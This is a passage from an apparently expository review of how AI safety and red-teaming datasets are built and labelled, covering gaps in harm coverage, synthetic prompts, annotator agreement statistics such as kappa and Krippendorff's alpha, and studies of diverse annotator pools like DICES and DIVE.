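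Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets. Ten of them reused existing datasets, and usually kept the definitions of harm that came with them. One participant had picked a dataset because earlier papers used it, which allowed a fair comparison with their results. That is a good reason for an individual researcher, but when everyone follows it, the harms that an early dataset left out tend to stay out, and the weaknesses of its prompts spread. A participant who had reused BeaverTails said that most of its more than 100 harmful actions were rewordings of the same few.

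Another participant mostly kept prompts about illegal activity because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. This choice may be sensible, but it ranks the harms, and anyone who downloads the dataset gets prompts selected by that ranking.

Several interviewees called coverage and diversity central to their work. But one judged a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in an existing taxonomy, a check that can't reveal harms the taxonomy omits. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues didn't measure whether size or headline scores bring rewards. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies decide what to collect.

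Some datasets divide a small number of items among many subcategories. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine safety datasets that combine images and text. Three have no subcategories. MMDS has 60 but only 4,484 items, an average of about 75 per subcategory. SPA-VL has 53 subcategories and 100,788 items, an average of about 1,900. Items are rarely spread evenly, so the smallest subcategories usually have fewer than these averages.

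SafeAtlas-VL has 15 categories, 55 subcategories and 1.5 million items. It builds its taxonomy on SPA-VL's, which combined several earlier ones. SafeAtlas-VL used the 55 subcategories to search for images, but its released harm labels give only the 15 broad categories, so anyone training a classifier to recognise a subcategory would have to label the images again. The search also assigned each image only to the subcategory it matched best, so an image that fits several subcategories counts toward just one.

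The gaps are wider outside English. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked 20 datasets covering Hausa, Swahili or French for material originally written in each language across six harm categories. French and Swahili each had such material for four categories, and Hausa for only two, hate speech and harassment. Neither Hausa nor Swahili had original material on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had no translated material on self-harm either.

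People often speak indirectly about these two subjects, so translated English examples may miss the expressions a Hausa speaker would use. Most of the translated datasets also kept their English categories unchanged.

A shortage of resources doesn't fully explain these results. Swahili had original material on misinformation because of a project about an election, while French had none. Coverage seems to depend heavily on what particular researchers cared about. Onuoha and colleagues also show that a Swahili dataset of 101,014 items merges three existing collections, and that posts from the same pool appear in four supposedly separate datasets under different labels. Adding up the sizes of these datasets would greatly overstate the amount of Swahili material.

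### Nearly three million prompts for 500 examples

Some subcategories of harm are so rare in ordinary traffic that dataset builders would struggle to collect enough examples. At the 0.017% rate OpenAI found for hateful threats, collecting 500 would require reading about 2.9 million randomly sampled prompts. At ten seconds per prompt, this would take one person about 8,200 hours, or roughly four working years. Three labels per prompt would take roughly twelve working years, and each additional language would require repeating the work.

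Builders instead search for likely examples, and the yield can be very high. Jo and colleagues collected videos using 167 keywords chosen to match their harm categories, 92 channels that were notorious for harmful content or that online communities had discussed as harmful, and lists from earlier studies. The trained students judged 78% of the videos they labelled to be harmful. They had no random sample for comparison, but it's hard to imagine that anything like 78% of YouTube is harmful.

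Some of the irrelevant results from such a search are useful. The keyword "suicide" also finds videos about prevention, which a classifier needs in its training data so that it doesn't learn to treat the word itself as harmful. The search can't find harm that nobody has yet described, because the keyword list won't include new slang for a drug and the channel list covers only channels with a bad reputation. Adding a modest random sample to the targeted one would give some idea of what the search misses, except among the rarest harms.

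Dataset builders can't legally collect some other kinds of material, such as sexual images of children, which are a crime to possess in most countries. Privacy is a milder problem. Ganguli and colleagues found 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information, such as addresses, and they removed anything that might be real personal data before publishing. Jo and colleagues point out that platforms also delete many of the videos that break their rules, which presumably removes much of the most harmful material before researchers can collect it. It is unclear how much of the thin coverage comes from these limits rather than from choice or neglect.

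Builders can write the missing examples or have a language model generate them, and then it no longer matters how rare real examples are. In an extreme case, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) had a language model write 30 unsafe prompts for each of the 996 labels in *Opir*'s three-level taxonomy. Generating prompts this way costs little more for an obscure harm than for a common one.

However, an equal quota for each of the finest labels gives the broader categories unequal amounts of data. The category for biological, medical and environmental harm has 177 of these labels and child safety has 30, so at 30 prompts per label they get 5,310 and 900 prompts respectively. The builders determined how much data each category got when they decided how finely to divide it, whether or not they intended this. Thirty prompts from one model may also be variations on one idea, as the participant who reused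 BeaverTails had found with its harmful actions.

The best of the resulting classifiers had an average accuracy of 0.54 at naming the type of harm across 17 tests, compared with about 0.40 for each of two rival systems. The results don't show how much the quota contributed, because Stepanov and Smechov also trained on parts of two existing datasets and don't report a version trained on the same number of prompts without equal quotas.

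Generated examples are a weaker remedy in languages that the generating and translating models handle badly. Onuoha and colleagues describe one project that generated and translated Hausa and Swahili material by the same process. The written policies in the Swahili material scored 93.3 for translation quality, while the Hausa ones scored 66.4, below the project's minimum of 70. The project released the Hausa policies anyway, so both languages are now nominally covered.

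### Changing the questions, the pay and the score

The obvious remedy for unticked boxes is to require a yes or no on every subcategory. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, did this with images of handwritten digits, many of them ambiguous. For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for all ten digits. The researchers chose this format to discourage satisficing, but they didn't compare it with a "select all" version, so the study doesn't show whether the format helps.

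The closest test on harmful content is the experiment by Kern and colleagues. Asking separate questions for each tweet raised the share marked hateful by less than three percentage points. A stronger test would use a long list of subcategories and items that experts had already labelled.

Asking a separate question about each of 55 subcategories would also take almost three minutes per item, at three seconds per answer. A faster design would ask about the broad categories first and go into detail only after a "yes", but annotators would soon notice that every "yes" brings more questions. Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which people gave false answers to shorten a questionnaire, and a branching form seems to create the same incentive.

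Giving each annotator one or two subcategories and many items may be better, and it resembles the layout that produced the most hate speech labels. The drawback is that annotators get bored. Kern and colleagues suspect that tiredness lowered the quality of their annotators' second pass through the same 50 tweets, though they haven't tested this.

Quotas for prompt writers would address the other half of the problem. A builder could ask for 200 prompts in each subcategory and close each one as it fills up, instead of letting people choose their topics. One participant interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had similarly fixed 22 categories in advance, while another had collected conversations first and then sorted them into six types. Fixed categories make gaps visible early, but they can miss harms that nobody anticipated.

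Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and their many "other" tags are a good reason to do so. A dataset builder could reserve perhaps a fifth of the budget for prompts on any subject. That figure is a guess, because no one seems to have compared different splits.

A quota requires people to write about unfamiliar harms, and paying more for subcategories that are still short of examples could make them want to. The increase would have to cover the extra time. If a good prompt about financial fraud takes twice as long to write as an insult and pays one and a half times as much, the writer still earns 25% less per hour writing about fraud. Higher rates would also give writers a reason to label ordinary insults as a rarer harm, so someone else would have to check the category before the bonus was paid.

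Paying a bonus for thinly covered subcategories also raises an ethical problem. Some have few examples because they are distressing to write about, and a bonus puts the most pressure on the people who need the money most. Rewarding breadth in this way appears to be untested for safety data. Researchers could test it fairly easily by randomly assigning writers to a flat or variable rate and comparing what they produce.

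Dataset builders respond to the scores that others use to judge them, so a different score might change what they collect. Suppose a guard model is right 95% of the time in 14 categories and 30% of the time in the fifteenth. Its average across categories is still about 91%. Scoring the model by its weakest category gives 30%, and the only way to raise that score is to work on the neglected harm. Averages can also hide large differences between tests. In the results for Opir, the classifier that averaged 0.54 scored 0.94 on its best test and 0.26 on its worst.

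However, chance can easily distort the lowest category score. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in all 15 categories and each category has only 20 test items, its lowest score will typically be around 65%. Builders might then spend money on a weakness that doesn't exist, or drop small categories from the test to protect their score. With 500 items per category, the lowest score would be about 77%, which is accurate enough to be useful. Scoring by the weakest category therefore works only after someone has paid for a few hundred good examples of each rare harm.

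## Measuring disagreement and finding its causes

Papers on safety datasets usually report disagreement as a single number, which is easy to misread when harm is rare and doesn't show why annotators disagreed. The reason matters because different causes need different fixes. More careful clicking can prevent accidental labels, which a clearer policy can't, but it won't settle a dispute about values.

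### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is that annotators can agree by chance. Two annotators who each mark a random 94% of items "safe" without reading them will agree about 89% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance if each annotator kept their own proportions of "safe" and "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random. *p*ₑ equals the product of the two annotators' shares of "safe" labels plus the product of their shares of "unsafe" labels. As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance agreement, and a negative value means worse agreement than chance.

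Suppose two annotators label the same 100 items:

| | Second annotator: safe | Second annotator: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: safe | 90 | 4 |
| First annotator: unsafe | 4 | 2 |

The two annotators agree on 92 of the 100 items, so percent agreement is 92%. Each marked 94 items safe and 6 unsafe, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.94² + 0.06², or about 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Random labelling at the same rates would have produced about 11.3 disagreements on average, and these annotators had 8, only 29% fewer.

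*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these measures, points out that alpha works with any number of annotators, allows for missing labels, and can treat a near miss on a graded scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. That suits safety datasets, where few annotators see every item. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting documents, gives the formulas for two possible labels:

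*D*ₒ = (1/*n*) Σ 2*n*ᵤ₀*n*ᵤ₁/(*m*ᵤ − 1)

*D*ₑ = 2*n*₀*n*₁/(*n*(*n* − 1))

The sum runs over items. Item *u* has *m*ᵤ labels, of which *n*ᵤ₀ are "safe" and *n*ᵤ₁ "unsafe". Across all items, *n*₀ labels are "safe" and *n*₁ "unsafe", for a total of *n*. The worked case has 200 labels, 188 safe and 12 unsafe. Each of the eight disputed items adds 2 to the sum, so *D*ₒ is 16/200, or 0.08. *D*ₑ is 0.113, and alpha is 0.29, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

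Alpha and kappa are only approximately equivalent for two annotators with no missing labels, although *Counting on Consensus* calls them equivalent. Suppose the first annotator had marked all eight disputed items unsafe and the second had marked them all safe. Alpha would stay at 0.29, because it pools both annotators' labels. Kappa would rise to 0.31, even though one annotator would be consistently stricter, because annotators who mark items unsafe at different rates agree less often by chance.

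### Why rare harms lower the coefficient

Kappa is low in the worked case mainly because nearly all the items were safe. If the annotators had agreed on 46 safe items and 46 unsafe ones, and still disagreed on eight, kappa would be 0.84. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with real data from veterinary medicine. Two examiners judging whether dogs were fit to breed agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, and 52 of those agreements were passes. Kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the agreed cases so that about half were passes, kappa rose to 0.77, although the examiners still agreed on 53 eyes.

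Kappa can fall sharply when harmful items are rare, even if annotators' skill stays the same. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of harmful items and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If half the items are harmful, they agree on 86% of items and kappa is 0.72. If 2% are harmful, they agree on 90% and kappa is 0.23. A low kappa therefore doesn't show that anyone worked badly, and it is risky to compare kappas between datasets with different proportions of harmful items. The 82% agreement among BeaverTails annotators corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63, more than twice the kappa in the 2% example, where agreement was 90%.

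A low kappa can also reflect a real problem with the labels. When 2% of items are harmful, about 73% of the "unsafe" labels from the two imaginary annotators are false alarms, so their low kappa is a good reason not to trust a single "unsafe" label, even from someone competent. Kappa can be high even when the sample is skewed. Kowalska and colleagues' examiners passed about 90% of the right eyes, disagreed on one of 58, and had a kappa of 0.91.

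Calculating agreement for each label separately is more useful, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* also recommends it for larger groups of annotators. For "unsafe", agreement is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of items both annotators marked unsafe, and *b* and *c* are the numbers marked unsafe by only the first and only the second. In the worked case, this is 4/12, or 33%, compared with 96% for "safe", which shows that the problem is in the harmful items. The formula is the same as for the F1 score in OpenAI's audits, with a second annotator in place of the auditor.

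Some researchers instead report an adjusted kappa, 2*p*ₒ − 1, which removes the effect of rarity and would be 0.84 here. But this only rescales percent agreement, so it hides the 33% just as much.

Coefficients for rare harms are also unstable. If the annotators in the worked case had agreed that two of their eight disputed items were unsafe, one originally labelled unsafe by each, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.54. In Kowalska and colleagues' study of 60 eyes, the kappa of 0.18 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.38. This instability makes fixed pass marks hard to defend. One convention treats an alpha of 0.8 as reliable and anything below 0.667 as unusable, but Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs for kappa somewhat arbitrary. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) sensibly reports percent agreement alongside both coefficients,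 because skewed labels are common in safety evaluation.

### Five causes of a split vote

None of these measures can distinguish a careless click from a moral disagreement. The eight disputes in the worked case could have any of five causes, each of which requires a different response.

| Cause | Example | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator misses a word or clicks the wrong button | Check the work or collect more labels |
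| Unclear item | A picture of spilled red paint looks like blood | Add context, or keep the split |
| Unclear policy | The policy doesn't cover replies that change the subject | Decide the question and write it down |
| Different reading of the policy | An annotator judges the prompt when asked to judge the picture | Retrain annotators or change the layout |
| Different values | Two people understand a satirical post and only one finds it offensive | Decide whose view the label should represent |

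Disagreement on a single item can have several causes. An annotator who has misread the policy can also make a careless mistake, and an unclear policy lets annotators' values influence their answers more.

The most direct test for slips is to have people label some of the same items again after a delay. They should usually correct a slip but repeat a label that reflects a settled view. In Röttger's descriptive group, pairs of annotators disagreed on about 26% of the posts. If the same people had changed 10% of their own labels on a second pass, and these changes were independent slips, their settled views would still have differed on about 20% of the posts, so most of the disagreement would have been real. The test is imperfect because people may remember their first answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are, and may waver on a close call without being careless. *Rating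 Roulette* (2025) studies the same kind of inconsistency in language models that act as judges.

Asking annotators for written reasons can distinguish a misreading from a difference in values. A second label can't, because both persist when the item is labeled again. "The user was racist" suggests that the annotator judged the wrong part of the conversation, while "changing the subject lets racism pass" suggests a view about what a good reply should do. But writing reasons takes time, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* cites psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Annotators may make up their explanations afterwards in good faith.

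If the dataset keeps each annotator's labels, patterns across items can be examined at no extra cost. Slips should be scattered, whereas a misreading or a firmly held value should affect items of a recognisable kind. If an item divides people who normally agree, it is probably unclear. The direction of the splits also helps identify the cause. If the same annotator had marked all eight disputed items in the worked case unsafe, that annotator would probably have a lower threshold for harm. Random slips would be an unlikely explanation, because eight coin tosses land the same way less than 1% of the time.

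### Separating the item from the annotator

*Multilevel models* look for these patterns statistically. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, used them on four English datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic comments. A simplified version of their model is:

rating = average + item effect + annotator effect + wording + traits + interactions + remainder

The item effect is how harmful people in general find a comment, and the annotator effect is how strict an annotator is. The wording terms cover features such as the number of slurs, and the trait terms cover annotator characteristics such as age or political views. An interaction allows a wording feature to matter more to some people than to others, or the effect of one trait to depend on another.

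Without the annotator effect, which accounts for who produced each label, an analysis may treat 50 labels from one very strict 60-year-old as 50 separate pieces of evidence that older people are strict. An earlier analysis of POPQUORN, one of the four datasets, found that annotators' demographic traits affected their ratings. Maurer and colleagues found no demographic trait that mattered by itself in that dataset, and suggest that adding the annotator effect may explain the difference.

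If each person labels an item only once, these models can't separate mistakes from that person's reaction to the particular comment, because both are part of the variation the models leave unexplained. Separating them would require repeat labels from the same people, and Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for how consistent annotators are with themselves.

### What annotators wrote about generated images

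Written reasons can also reveal harms that the label set left out. In *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues had 637 people judge 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The prompts came from a collection designed to provoke harmful pictures. Each person saw about 50 image-prompt pairs and rated how harmful the image was to themselves and how harmful others would find it. Participants also chose reasons from a short list that included stereotypes, sexual content and violence, and left a total of 5,372 optional comments.

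Many comments described something the list did not cover. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions. Nearly half were about images marked violent, but images marked "not harmful" had the second-highest number. People were disturbed by distorted faces and misplaced body parts, which developers usually treat as quality defects. One annotator dismissed a distorted face as harmless, while another thought the distortion in a different image was "indicative of pain". Another 168 comments expressed confusion about the prompt or the picture.

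Annotators disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what they were judging. The instructions were to give priority to the image, but many comments were about the prompt, or noted that a racist prompt had produced an innocent picture. Nudity also seemed to distract annotators from other harms, so they might label a sexualised image that relied on a stereotype only as sexual. The researchers suggest asking for a primary and a secondary harm, which would at least give annotators a reason to look for a second one.

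People can disagree because an item is unclear. Wang and colleagues give the example of an image made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", for which 28 annotators chose "violent" as a reason and four chose "not harmful". Some comments pointed out that the paint would look like blood to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. Whether the image is violent therefore depends partly on whether its eventual audience will see the prompt, which annotators can't know.

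The study is good evidence that the categories missed some kinds of harm, but weak evidence of how often they did. Annotators commented on only 16.8% of the pairs they rated, and a third of them never commented. Mentions of fear amount to less than 1% of all ratings. The researchers also couldn't ask follow-up questions, so in many cases they had to guess what annotators meant by "weird" or "disturbing".

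Their attempt to link comments to moral concerns is less convincing. They used a language model to detect six moral themes in the comments and found that two of them, care for others and purity, were associated with slightly lower agreement. But the regression coefficients were only 0.04, and the model detected both themes poorly. On a test set, its F1 score was 0.54 for care and 0.24 for purity, and it missed 80% of the comments about purity.

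### Inferring a policy from someone's labels

Most datasets don't include comments from annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* instead uses the labels to infer the rules an annotator seems to follow, which it calls the annotator's safety policy.

The researchers first had a language model list words and phrases relevant to safety in BeaverTails. They removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest, which left 483 concepts such as "ammunition". Software then tagged each text with the concepts it contained, about ten on average. The tags record only what a text contains, not whether that content is harmful, so that differences in judgement show up in the next step.

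Researchers can look for the causes of disagreement by fitting a small model to each annotator's labels. One version gives every concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" when the weights of the concepts present in a text reach a threshold. The other learns rules of the form "unsafe if the text contains A and B, or C". Both classify a text as safe unless something in it counts as evidence of harm. Because all annotators' models use the same concepts, researchers can compare them and list the rules that one annotator seems to follow and another doesn't.

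For validation, the researchers used five language models as annotators on two datasets. On the part of BeaverTails about drugs, weapons and banned substances, each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of items. The researchers infer that relabelling BeaverTails with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. Disagreement between language models is weak evidence for a claim about people, but the figure is plausible because the original annotators disagreed at a similar rate.

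The inferred policies predicted the language models' labels on new items with 71–83% accuracy on BeaverTails and 74–80% on the other dataset, WildGuardMix. The paper's summary reports over 80%, which is true for only some of the models. Accuracy also makes the method look better than it is, because the rule-based version missed between 22% and 53% of the items that a model had marked unsafe.

A more persuasive test used annotators with known differences. The researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, then inferred a policy for each. Every rule unique to the first copy's policy was about drugs, and every rule unique to the second's was about weapons. In another test, they edited texts to remove the concepts that had supposedly made them unsafe. The annotators changed their verdicts on a large proportion of the edited texts, which suggests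 that many of the concepts did influence the labels. But some edits only added a disclaimer and left the dangerous content in place.

The two copies of GPT-4o were an easy case because their policies differed by one clear instruction, which is rarely true of people. All the individual annotators in the validation were language models, so the tests don't show how well the method recovers one person's policy.

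The patterns the method found in DICES, such as some annotators' objection to replies that changed the subject, are good evidence that the disagreements were not random slips. They can't show whether those annotators had read the policy differently or simply thought such replies were wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that their method reveals what people disagree about but not why. A dataset's makers could use it to find a dozen revealing items and ask annotators for their reasons on only those, which would cost much less than asking about every item.

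### Predicting which items will divide people

If wording and annotators' traits explained most disagreement, researchers could predict a split before collecting any labels. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, used models to try to predict the variance of each comment's ratings from its text alone. The variance is 0 when everyone agrees and grows as the ratings spread out. They used three datasets of comments rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity, with averages of roughly 4, 11 and 5 ratings per comment.

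The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance ranged from 0.29 to 0.45 across datasets and models. Squaring these figures suggests that the text accounted for roughly 8–20% of the differences in rank. Four or five ratings give only a rough measure of how divided people are, which probably lowered the correlations. The correlations were highest for the hate speech data, which had the most ratings per comment, although the datasets also differed in other ways.

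Elaborate training methods helped little. A simple baseline that learned only the share of ratings in the upper half of the scale reached 0.44 on the hate speech data, compared with 0.45 for the best method. The models also scored an F1 of 0.92 at predicting whether a toxicity item would have any disagreement, but always answering "yes" would have scored the same, because about 85% of those items had some.

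Variance doesn't distinguish a spread of mild opinions from two opposing camps. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore propose an *opposition index*:

2 × min(*P*_low, *P*_high) × (1 − *P*_mid)

The three terms are the shares of ratings at the low end, the high end and the middle of the scale. The index is 1 if half the annotators choose each end, and 0 if either end gets no ratings. One comment in the data told men not to use insulting words for their girlfriends, and repeated the words. Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, so its index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Presumably some annotators reacted to the words and others to the comment's message.

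Maurer and colleagues added annotators' traits, using up to 19 of them alongside more than 300 features of wording. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero. They kept an effect only if its 90% credible interval, the range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value according to the model, excluded zero. In POPQUORN, seven effects met this criterion. Five concerned wording alone, and two were interactions between wording and a trait. For example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In a second dataset, 15 effects met the criterion, 11 of them about wording alone. Only the effect of words with negative sentiment appeared in both datasets.

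Even within a dataset, the results were only partly repeatable. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators of a third dataset into two halves that had similar backgrounds and had rated the same comments. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. This is a strong reason not to assume that the traits that influence ratings in one dataset matter for people in general. One surviving effect linked Hindu annotators to lower ratings of comments with slang and misspellings, but this was apparently an accident of which annotators had been given which comments.

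In the fourth dataset, the only traits that mattered by themselves in all three samples were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Asking about either is close to asking for the toxicity rating again, so the answers predict the rating without explaining much. Maurer and colleagues decline to compare effect sizes because the traits and wording features aren't all on the same scale. Their results therefore help identify factors worth investigating, but don't measure how much of the disagreement each one causes.

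Predictions of disagreement from text are least reliable for the most divisive comments. When the actual opposition index was close to 1, Zhang and Çöltekin's models typically predicted about 0.4. Such comments were rare in the training data, a few careless ratings can create a false split, and some disagreement comes from the annotators' politics or experience, which can't be inferred from the text. A team that used these predictions to assign extra annotators would have trouble telling its most divisive items from moderately disputed ones.

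## Recruiting a diverse pool and what it reveals

A dataset maker who wants to know how different people see an item has to ask them, and a few annotators chosen at random often won't include members of smaller groups. If a group forms 10% of the annotator pool, three random draws miss it entirely about 73% of the time (0.9³ = 0.73). Five draws miss it 59% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring the chance of missing the group below 5%. Even when one of three annotators belongs to the group, the majority label often stays the same because the other two can outvote them. Under random assignment, two or more of the three come from the group on only about 3% of items.

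### Whom to balance, and how

Each extra trait makes recruitment slower and leaves fewer people in each group. Partly for these reasons, Aroyo and colleagues balanced DICES on only a few traits. The recruitment platform also limits how a team can define its groups. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, used Prolific to recruit annotators for DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images. They filled their "East Asian" groups from Prolific's "East Asian" and "Middle Eastern" categories, so any finding about that group describes an unusual mix of people.

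Balancing each trait separately can leave whole combinations of traits out of the pool. A pool that is half women and half White could consist entirely of White women and Black men, so nobody could separate the effects of gender and ethnicity. Setting a target for every combination prevents this, but the number of groups multiplies. Two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities make 30 groups, so 20 people per group requires 600 annotators.

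A team also has to choose between recruiting equal numbers from each group and recruiting in proportion to the population. Proportional recruitment gives an overall average that needs no correction, but in a pool of 120, a group that forms 5% of the population gets only six people. Equal numbers allow better comparisons between groups but distort the average. Suppose 60% of a group with a 10% population share would call a reply unsafe, compared with 30% of everyone else. The population average is 33%, but if the group fills half the pool, the pool's average is 45%. Weighting each group's votes by its population share brings the estimate back to 33%, though with more random error. Anyone can apply these weights later if the dataset records which group each label came from.

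Comparisons between groups are cleanest when every annotator rates every item, because the groups can't differ just from having seen different items. But this limits the dataset to the number of items one person can rate. DICES annotators took a median of two minutes per conversation, so rating 350 provocative conversations meant nearly 12 hours of work for each person. Rastogi and colleagues gave each person only about 50 of DIVE's 1,000 images and divided the full set among the members of each group, so each group covered 936 images on average. This seems the better design for a large dataset.

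Giving each group its own items is much riskier. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reviews eight safety datasets with annotators from several countries. In one of them, the annotators from each culture rated a separate set of images. If one culture's ratings are harsher in such a dataset, the cause could be the annotators or the images.

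### DICES and its lenient majority

For the smaller of the two parts of DICES, Aroyo and colleagues wanted 120 annotators in the United States, ten for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. They recruited 123, who each judged all 350 conversations. The 104 people left after quality checks were unevenly spread across the age bands, with 49 from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people. Thirteen identified as multiracial, which was not one of the four planned groups.

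The larger part has 990 conversations and 173 annotators, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. Each annotator judged only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 labels. The researchers built this part to compare the two countries. It has no gold labels, so the comparison between crowd and experts uses only the smaller part, whose annotators were all American.

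The crowd's majority label conflicted with the gold label on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these the crowd was more lenient. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, or about 105 conversations. The reverse happened on 4%, or about 14. If roughly half of the gold labels were "unsafe", as the sampling plan suggests, the crowd's label was "safe" for about three in five of the conversations that experts labeled "unsafe".

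Majority voting accounts for some of this. A third of all labels were "unsafe", but a conversation that 40% of annotators call unsafe is still labelled safe. The experts also came from the staff who write the guidelines, while the crowd's instructions left important cases open. Wang and colleagues found patterns in these conflicts related to the structure and content of the conversations and to the reasons behind the ratings. They argue against treating the gold labels as ground truth, so the 34% is a poor estimate of how often the crowd was wrong.

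The result still counts against the hope that a diverse pool will catch more harm. Replacing the experts' labels with this crowd's majority would have added 14 conversations to those labelled unsafe and removed 105. A team that recruits varied annotators and then takes a simple majority discards much of that variety.

### DIVE's thirty groups

The comments about distorted faces and red paint discussed earlier come from DIVE. Rastogi and colleagues combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities into 30 groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. The 637 annotators who remained after quality checks rated harm to themselves and to others from 0 to 4.

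The pool was less varied in other ways. Everyone lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education, and had opted in to studies with harmful content. People who find such images unbearable probably did not sign up, so the ratings may understate how harmful the public would find the images.

Overall agreement was low (coefficient 0.24), partly because the researchers prioritized images on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They then compared groups, holding the other traits and the topic of the image constant. When a woman and a man rated harm to themselves, the woman gave the higher score with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black annotator gave a higher score than a White one was 0.57. For Generation Z compared with people aged 44 and over, it was 0.503, a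 difference detectable with nearly 32,000 responses but too small to matter.

If the scores followed a bell curve, 0.57 would correspond to a modest gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Black annotators gave an average score of 1.20 and White annotators 0.77. When people rated harm to others, the gaps narrowed to 0.53 for ethnicity and 0.52 for gender. That question is hard to interpret because annotators don't usually have to say whom they mean by "others", as Wang and colleagues point out in their study of the comments. One person may picture the general public and another the group that the image insults.

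Differences of this size can still change whether an image is flagged. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set of scores, and looked for images that the group would probably flag and the others would probably pass. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 such images among the 450 chosen for bias, or about 6%. Women flagged 9 to 14 more in each of the three categories of bias, violence and sexual content.

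The researchers also compared the diverse annotators with five people trained in safety policy, who had judged the same images earlier. The trained annotators missed many images that the diverse pool considered biased. This seems to be the opposite of the DICES result, but the choice of images exaggerates the misses. In the collection that DIVE drew on, the submitter and all five trained annotators had agreed on "unsafe" for 44% of images. Such images make up only 5.5% of DIVE, while all five trained annotators had passed 37% of DIVE's images. On an ordinary sample, they would have missed a smaller share.

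### The group association index

A group can be stricter than average without its members agreeing about which items are harmful. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, proposed a measure of shared judgement called the *group association index*:

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between members and non-members

The numerator is Krippendorff's alpha for the group. The denominator is a similar coefficient calculated only from pairs of one member and one outsider. A value of 1 means membership makes no difference to agreement. Above 1, members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Below 1, they agree more with outsiders, which suggests the group combines people with quite different views.

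In DIVE, for example, Black annotators from Generation Z had an agreement of 0.326 with each other and 0.235 with everyone else, so their index is 1.38. The other values are below. An asterisk marks those that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Group | All | Gen X and older | Millennial | Gen Z | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.12* | 1.06 | 1.29* | 1.38* | 1.07 | 1.12 |
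| White | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| East Asian | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Latinx | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| All ethnicities | – | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

Crossing the traits was worthwhile here because a pool balanced only on ethnicity would have shown a mild effect for Black annotators and hidden the difference between younger and older Black annotators. The six combinations of gender and age that the table leaves out were all between 0.98 and 1.06.

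The index is a ratio, so a group can have a high value even if its members disagree a lot. Black annotators from Generation Z had the highest index, but agreement among them was only 0.33, so one or two members would be a poor guide to what the rest think.

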